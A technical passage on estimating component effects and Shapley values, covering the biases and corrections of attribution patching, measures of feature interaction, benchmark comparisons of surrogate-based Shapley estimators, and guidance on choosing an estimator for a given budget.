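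Interactions between separate components do not cause this bias. Suppose component i moves a fraction tᵢ of the way to its patched value, and the metric changes by t₁ + 6·t₁·t₂·t₃. At the starting point, where every tᵢ is 0, the derivative with respect to t₁ is 1, which is the correct effect of patching component 1 alone. A larger interaction would not change this derivative.

If we instead treat the three components as one, they move together and the metric changes by t + 6t³. The exact effect is then 7, but the derivative at the start is still 1. Interactions inside a component therefore add curvature that the derivative misses, while interactions between components do not affect the estimate. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to first order, the effects of orthogonal parts of a network's state add up to the effect of the whole state. Kramár and colleagues expect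 smaller components to behave more linearly, and suggest ordinary activation patching for whole layers.

They found two common ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation, which happens when the model attends almost entirely to one position, so the attention weight is close to a flat part of its curve. For example, if the weight is a logistic function of the underlying score and a patch lowers that score from 6 to 0, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, but the gradient at 6 predicts a drop of only 0.015.

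The other source of bias is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11% reduces the estimated total to 0.001.

To correct for saturation, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the steps after them. To correct for cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They tested these methods on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the components with the largest effects better than subsampling and the other alternatives did, and the two corrections improved it further.

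### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang instead add ½ · δᵀHδ to a component's estimate. This correction does not help with the merged component above, because the second derivative of t + 6t³ is zero at the start. Dividing the path into K steps and applying the correction at each step reduces the error to 6/K², so five steps give an estimate of 6.76, where the true value is 7.

They tested both versions on attention heads and neurons. The table shows the mean absolute error for the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of the true effects. In the names task, the model completes sentences such as "Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", and in the factual task it recalls a fact.

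| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

On Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single step overshoots. The factual results are more puzzling. On Gemma-2-2B, averaging the gradient at ten points along the path also leaves an error of 41%, yet the estimate must reach the exact effect if the path is smooth and there are enough steps. Either the metric changes abruptly on the path, or the gradients and the patches correspond to slightly different interventions.

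The curvature comes mainly from the layers after the component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with only the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%.

One test of whether a component needs correction is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the linear estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with a relative error above 50%. But only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

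Correcting a flagged component's estimate this way takes more compute than measuring its effect exactly. The curvature term requires a forward pass and two backward passes for each component, while activation patching gives the exact effect in one forward pass.

### Correcting with a few exact measurements

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measure some components exactly and use the results to correct the estimates for the others. As when correcting a surrogate's residual, they use exact measurements to estimate the error of a fast approximation. On GPT-2, they found that four components accounted for 80% of the test error, and that each component's error on one set of prompts strongly predicted its error on another.

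For a single prompt, their method, GUIDED-AP, works as follows:

1. Estimate all effects in a layer with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons into eight groups by the size of their estimates, and measure 64 neurons exactly, drawn equally from the groups.
3. Take the median error of these 64 estimates.
4. Measure the 192 neurons with the largest remaining estimates exactly.
5. Add the median error to the estimates of all unmeasured neurons.

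Correcting a layer's estimates with the median error of 64 neurons reduces the total error if most errors in the layer have the same sign. The median works better than the mean because a few very large errors hardly affect it. The 64 neurons also have to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings.

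On tasks involving names, facts and subject-verb agreement, GUIDED-AP had a lower mean absolute error than using the same computing time for exact measurements of the largest estimates. The error was 17% to 26% lower on Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% lower on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% lower on Qwen3-32B. Recalculating the metric at higher numerical precision reduced the gain on Gemma-2-9B to between 10% and 23%.

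The next table compares the methods on the names task with Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. All methods that measure or correct selected neurons do so for 256 of them. The error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| with exact measurements of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
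| with one-step curvature correction | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| with four-step curvature correction | 1.31% | 131.5 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Activation patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons in four steps took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. The errors are much smaller than those Zhang and Wang reported, but they cover all neurons in a layer instead of the five components with the largest effects.

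Over many prompts, GUIDED-AP learns a separate correction for each component. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, then added each head's average error to its average estimate on 100 new prompts. On the factual task, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% on Qwen3-8B and 79% on Qwen2.5-7B, although the measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. Using the measurements directly as estimates of the average effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using them for correction. Where the correction helps at all, it becomes worthwhile after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

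The method does not always help. On the names task with Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error of the averages by 52%. It measures a head mainly on prompts where the head's estimated effect is large, and the average error on those prompts can differ from the average over all prompts. Zhang and colleagues consider this selection bias a likely explanation.

They also tested a way to learn the errors without exact patches. It moves all heads at once, each with a random sign zᵢ of +1 or −1. If Gᵢⱼ is the second derivative of the metric with respect to tᵢ and tⱼ, one such probe gives, for head i,

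Gᵢᵢ + Σ Gᵢⱼ·zᵢ·zⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i

The signs make the sum average to zero, leaving the head's own curvature. Interactions between heads therefore cause no bias here, but they can cause very large variance. On the names task with Qwen3-8B, the median ratio of the noise in one probe to the head's own curvature rose from 5.8 with 32 heads to 77 with all 1,152. At a ratio of 77, it takes about 6,000 probes to reduce the noise to the size of the curvature.

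Zhang and colleagues used only 400 probes, each of which took as long as about 15 exact measurements. The probes still reduced the error of the average effects on the factual task by 46%. On the names task with Qwen2.5-7B, where the exact measurements had made the averages less accurate, the probes reduced the error by about 8%. The probes avoid the selection bias because they cover every head on every calibration prompt.

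## Which estimator suits a model with strong interactions?

The best estimator depends on how well a linear function fits v, which is rarely known in advance. A pilot sample of evaluations can measure the fit, and the estimator can reuse those evaluations.

### Measuring the strength of interactions

One test is to fit a linear function and an ensemble of trees to the same evaluations, then compare how well they predict coalitions that neither has seen:

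1. Draw complementary pairs of coalitions, with every size equally likely, and evaluate v on them.
2. Divide the pairs into ten groups, keeping both members of a pair in the same group.
3. Fit both surrogates to nine groups and predict ½·[v(S) − v(Sᶜ)] for each pair in the tenth. Repeat this for every group.
4. Compute R² for each surrogate over all the held-out pairs.

The third step predicts only the odd part of v because the even part doesn't affect Shapley values. With all coalitions weighted equally, a linear function accounts for 54% of the variance of v in the running example, v = x1 + 6·x1·x2·x3, but 83% of the variance of its odd part. For x1 + 6·x1·x2, the figures are 74% and 100%, so paired KernelSHAP is exact even though an R² for all of v would suggest strong interactions.

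The two R² values also indicate how much a tree surrogate would help. If the linear R² is 0.6 and the tree R² is 0.9, the trees reduce the mean squared residual from 40% of the variance to 10%. An estimator that samples the trees' residuals should need about a quarter as many evaluations as one that samples the linear model's residuals. This is approximate because the smallest and largest coalitions influence Shapley estimates more than their share of the sample would suggest.

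If the trees do no better than the linear function, interactions may be weak, or the sample may be too small to fit them. A linear R² close to 1 means the interactions are weak. If both R² values are low, repeating the fits with half of the sample helps. Witter and colleagues found that the error of a linear surrogate levelled off as the sample grew, while that of tree surrogates kept falling, for both neural networks and random forests. A tree R² that is higher with the full sample than with half of it therefore suggests that more evaluations would help.

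R² describes v as a whole. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure for each feature to find out which ones interact. It treats the coalitions as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ by one feature. Each edge has a marginal contribution, the change in v from one end to the other.

For feature i, the method keeps the contributions on the edges that add i and sets all others to zero. It then uses least squares to fit a value function vᵢ whose changes along the edges approximate these numbers. The Shapley value of i is vᵢ(N) − vᵢ(∅), where N is the full coalition, and the differences that remain after the fit form the Shapley residual of i. If i has no interactions, the residual is zero.

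Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with v = x1 + 2·x2·x3. Feature 2 adds nothing without feature 3 and adds 2 with it. The best v₂ is 0 if both features are absent, 0.5 with only feature 2, −0.5 with only feature 3, and 1 with both:

| Edge | Contribution of feature 2 | Change in v₂ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| add 2 without 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| add 2 with 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| add 3 without 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
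| add 3 with 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Each edge occurs twice, with and without feature 1, so the squared residuals sum to 2. The squares of all marginal contributions in the game sum to 20. The scaled norm, which Kumar and colleagues use to compare games, is therefore √(2/20), or about 0.32.

The residuals of features 2 and 3 are equal and opposite, which means that these two features interact only with each other. Feature 1 has no residuals. The additive game x1 + x2 + x3 has the same Shapley values, 1 for each feature, but its residuals are all zero.

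The calculation needs v for every coalition, and with 20 features the cube has more than ten million edges. The method is therefore practical only for games small enough to compute exact Shapley values. The residuals also depend on the removal convention. For an additive model of two features with correlation α, Kumar and colleagues found that conditional removal gives residuals proportional to α.

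### Checking variance and bias

Repeated runs of an estimator with fresh samples show its variance but not its bias, because bias shifts every run by the same amount. Detecting bias requires comparing the results with those of an estimator known to be unbiased, such as permutation sampling or a cross-fitted correction.

For example, the surrogate x1 + 4.5·x1·x2·x3 gives feature 1 of the running example a value of 2.5 instead of 3. Permutation sampling needs 128 orders before this difference of 0.5 equals two standard errors, but 8 orders are enough if we sample the surrogate's residual. The correction in a cross-fitted estimator already estimates the surrogate's bias, so checking for that bias needs no further evaluations.

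Comparing totals is a check that takes less computation. The Shapley values of a surrogate f add up to f(N) − f(∅), and any difference between that sum and v(N) − v(∅) is bias. Matching totals are only weak evidence that the individual values are unbiased.

In the OddSHAP benchmark, Fumagalli and colleagues tested a tree surrogate with and without a correction. Omitting the correction increased the mean squared error in all eight games, by a factor of 1.4 for breast-cancer data and about 12 for film reviews.

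### What the benchmarks found

Witter and colleagues compared estimators on eight tabular data sets, allowing 40 evaluations per feature. They explained neural networks on the four data sets with fewer than 30 features and random forests on the four larger ones. They divided the squared error by the sum of the squared exact values and averaged the result over ten runs. The average error of Regression MSR with trees was 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's.

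Regression MSR's advantage over Leverage SHAP varied greatly between data sets. Its error was about 280 times lower on a health survey but only 1.1 times lower on synthetic data with independent features. Leverage SHAP was more accurate on the real-estate data. All methods had relative errors of about 10⁻⁸ there, so v was probably almost linear. The bike-rental and breast-cancer data sets account for about four fifths of Leverage SHAP's average error, and Regression MSR's error was about three times lower on each.

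Witter and colleagues also tested attributions that weight coalition sizes differently from the Shapley value. On the four larger data sets, Regression MSR with trees had an average error 390 times lower than the best earlier method. The linear version reduced the error by a factor of 70, so most of this gain came from using any surrogate at all.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven methods on eight games, with 74 to 115 evaluations per feature. They explained 30 predictions in each game. The table shows the mean squared errors of four methods.

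| Game | Features | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | Regression MSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 14 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Real estate | 15 | 5.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Images, vision transformer | 16 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
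| Synthetic, IL60 | 60 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Synthetic, CG60 | 60 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Health survey | 79 | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crime | 101 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP is the most accurate of the four estimators in all six games with tree models. Regression MSR has the lowest error for the two neural networks, but its lead on images is doubtful because the median errors are almost equal, at 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ for Regression MSR and 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ for OddSHAP.

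The benchmark of Thies and colleagues is the broadest, with 54 data sets that include tables, images, texts, graphs and image–text pairs. It mainly measures how accurately methods estimate interactions, so it provides less evidence about single-feature attributions. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an extension of KernelSHAP to interactions, often by orders of magnitude. Linear regression with interaction terms was competitive as a surrogate and sometimes more accurate than trees, but it needed too many terms to be practical for games with many features.

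### Weaknesses of the benchmarks

Tree surrogates may have an advantage when the explained model also consists of trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that ProxySHAP also did well on other types of models. In the OddSHAP benchmark, OddSHAP's error was 4 to 670 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on the six tabular and synthetic games, which use XGBoost models, but only 1.7 and 2.7 times lower on the two neural networks. Tree models also have fewer high-order interactions, which may explain part of the difference.

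The results of Witter and colleagues show that tree surrogates can also work well for neural networks. Averaging their published errors separately for the two types of model gives the following:

| Explained model | Permutation sampling | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP | Regression MSR with trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four neural networks | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Four random forests | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

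Leverage SHAP's error was 3.8 times Regression MSR's for the neural networks and 2.7 times for the forests. But these networks were trained on tabular data and may have much weaker interactions than a language model. The bike rentals data alone also contributes three quarters of Leverage SHAP's average error in the first row.

On the breast cancer dataset, Regression MSR had about a third of Leverage SHAP's error in the tests by Witter and colleagues, but nine times its error in those by Fumagalli and colleagues. The tests used different models, removal conventions, budgets and tree software, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. A ranking of estimators from one setup may not hold in another, even on the same data.

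Mean error can also depend on a few difficult predictions. On the crime data, Regression MSR had a lower mean error than Leverage SHAP but a higher median error (0.36 versus 0.27).

The deep networks in the OddSHAP benchmark had only 14 and 16 features because computing the exact values required evaluating every coalition. With 14 features, 1,440 evaluations cover 9% of all coalitions. If we divide these evaluations equally between coalition sizes and don't repeat any, they include every coalition of sizes 1, 2, 12 and 13. With 64 features and the same budget per feature, they include every coalition only for sizes 1 and 63. High-order interactions may therefore be harder to estimate in long inputs than these tests suggest.

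The three benchmarks are also not independent. R. Teal Witter is an author of all three papers, and Fabian Fumagalli of two. Each paper proposes the method that performs best overall in its tests. The code is public and the papers include cases where their methods lose, but comparisons by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

### Choosing an estimator

The table gives a starting point for choosing an estimator of Shapley values. "Strong" means trees fit the odd part of v with a clearly higher held-out R² than a linear function does.

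| Evaluations | Interactions | Time per evaluation | Averaged over inputs? | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 2ⁿ | any | any | either | exact calculation |
| up to 5n | any | any | no | tree surrogate without correction |
| 5n to 40n | any | any | no | paired Leverage SHAP |
| over 40n | weak | any | no | paired Leverage SHAP |
| over 40n | strong, tabular model | 1 ms or more | no | OddSHAP |
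| over 40n | strong, deep network | 1 ms or more | no | cross-fitted Regression MSR with trees |
| over 40n | strong | well below 1 ms | no | paired Leverage SHAP with more evaluations |
| 5n to 40n | any | any | yes | cross-fitted Regression MSR with a linear surrogate |
| over 40n | weak | any | yes | cross-fitted Regression MSR with a linear surrogate |
| over 40n | strong | any | yes | cross-fitted Regression MSR with trees |

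**Exact calculation.** A game with 14 features can be solved exactly because it has 16,384 coalitions, fewer than the 20,000 evaluations in Fumagalli and colleagues' largest budget. Software with access to the trees can also calculate exact values for larger tree ensembles.

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli et al.) notes that ProxySPEX, an uncorrected tree surrogate, outperforms KernelSHAP only when there are fewer than five evaluations per feature. ProxySPEX's bias may be large at such budgets, so its attributions are suitable only for a rough ranking.

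With **5n to 40n** evaluations, fitting interactions can reduce accuracy. Witter and colleagues found that Regression MSR with trees was less accurate than KernelSHAP at small budgets because the trees did not fit v well. With 64 features and 640 evaluations, trees have to find the important interactions among 41,664 possible triples from only 320 pairs of coalitions, while a linear function has only 64 coefficients to fit.

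Polynomials have the same problem, sometimes even at larger budgets. In the OddSHAP benchmark, third-order PolySHAP had about two to three evaluations per coefficient on the two neural networks, and its error was 4% higher than Leverage SHAP's on film reviews and 9% higher on images. The 40n limit is approximate, and a clearly higher R² for trees on held-out pairs would justify using them below it.

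With a budget over 40n and weak interactions, trees have little left to fit if a linear function already fits the odd part of v well. For example, Leverage SHAP had the lowest error in Witter and colleagues' real-estate result.

With strong interactions and budgets over 40n, OddSHAP was more accurate than Regression MSR on tabular models, and Regression MSR was at least as good on deep networks. The deep-network evidence comes from only two games, so the choice there is uncertain. Most of OddSHAP's evidence comes from budgets near 100n. At 40n, it can fit only about 4n terms.

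Fumagalli and colleagues also compared the methods by total running time, simulating models that take from 1 millisecond to 1 second per evaluation. At 1 millisecond, the methods compared much as they did with equal numbers of evaluations, so the fitting time hardly mattered. If the model is much faster, a case the benchmark did not test, using that time for more evaluations may be better.

Cross-fitting suits averages over many inputs, because averaging does not remove a bias that the estimates share. With a linear surrogate, cross-fitting loses little accuracy on each input and avoids the uncorrected tree surrogate at small budgets.

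Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. Thies and colleagues found that tuning XGBoost substantially improved the surrogate but took a lot of computation. They then identified fixed settings that often worked well and were about as accurate as full tuning at small and medium budgets.

### An example with a language model

Suppose a language model answers a question from a prompt with 64 sentences, and we want the Shapley value of each sentence. We have time for 6,400 evaluations, or 100 per sentence. At half a second each, they take about 53 minutes.

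We begin with a pilot of 640 complementary pairs, which takes about 11 minutes. Suppose the held-out R² on the odd part is 0.55 for a linear function and 0.75 for trees. The trees then leave 25% of the variance unexplained, compared with 45% for the linear function, so correcting the trees' estimate should be about as accurate as using a linear estimator with 1.8 times as many evaluations. Since the model is a deep network and the budget is over 40n, we choose cross-fitted Regression MSR with trees.

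To measure the variance, we split the budget into two independent runs of 3,200 evaluations each, including the pilot, and average their results. We estimate the average variance of the combined result as a quarter of the mean squared difference between the runs over the 64 sentences. Each run still has 50 evaluations per sentence, but its trees fit somewhat less well than trees trained on the full sample would.

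Different pilot results could change the choice. On HotpotQA prompts of about this length, Kang and colleagues measured R² values of only 0.53 for a linear function and 0.63 for SPEX. If the R² values on the odd part were similar, modelling interactions would help only about as much as running 27% more evaluations, and paired Leverage SHAP would be a reasonable and simpler choice.

The gap was much larger for short HotpotQA prompts, but a prompt with 12 sentences has only 4,096 coalitions, so we could compute its exact Shapley values in 34 minutes.

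### When to report interactions too

Even an exact Shapley value compresses a feature's interactions into a single number. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which this hides discrimination. An admissions model uses only gender g and department d, each coded as 1 or −1:

f = g + d − 2·g·d

The model admits applicants if f is positive, which happens only when g and d have opposite signs. For an applicant with g = d = 1, the output is 0. If the features are independent and both average zero, each feature alone gives an output of 1, so the interaction is −2. Splitting it equally gives each feature −1, which cancels its own effect of 1. Both Shapley values are therefore zero, although changing the applicant's gender would change the decision.

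An explanation should include interactions as well as attributions if features with small Shapley values have large Shapley residuals, or if a surrogate uses such features in large interactions. Interactions also matter if readers may use the explanation to decide what to change. For the model x1 + 2·x2·x3 with all three inputs equal to 1, every Shapley value is 1 under marginal removal when the inputs are independent and average zero. But raising x2 by 1 increases the output by 2, twice as much as raising x1 by 1.

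Some questions are about combinations of features, such as which words CLIP, an image–text model, connects with which parts of an image. Thies and colleagues point out that single-feature values do not show these connections, so they estimated pair interactions for 200 captioned images. Exact values were not available, so they ranked the image patches and words by each explanation and tested how the score changed as they inserted or deleted them in that order. By this measure, ProxySHAP gave better explanations than ProxySPEX and a regression-based method.

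A prompt with 64 sentences has 2,016 pairs, so reporting only the largest interactions is more practical. Estimates of these interactions are often less reliable than estimates of the Shapley values. An explanation should state which interaction index it uses. In the running example, every pair has a Shapley interaction index of 3, although v contains no pair term. Adding these indices to the Shapley values would count the same interaction twice, because each feature's Shapley value already includes its share.
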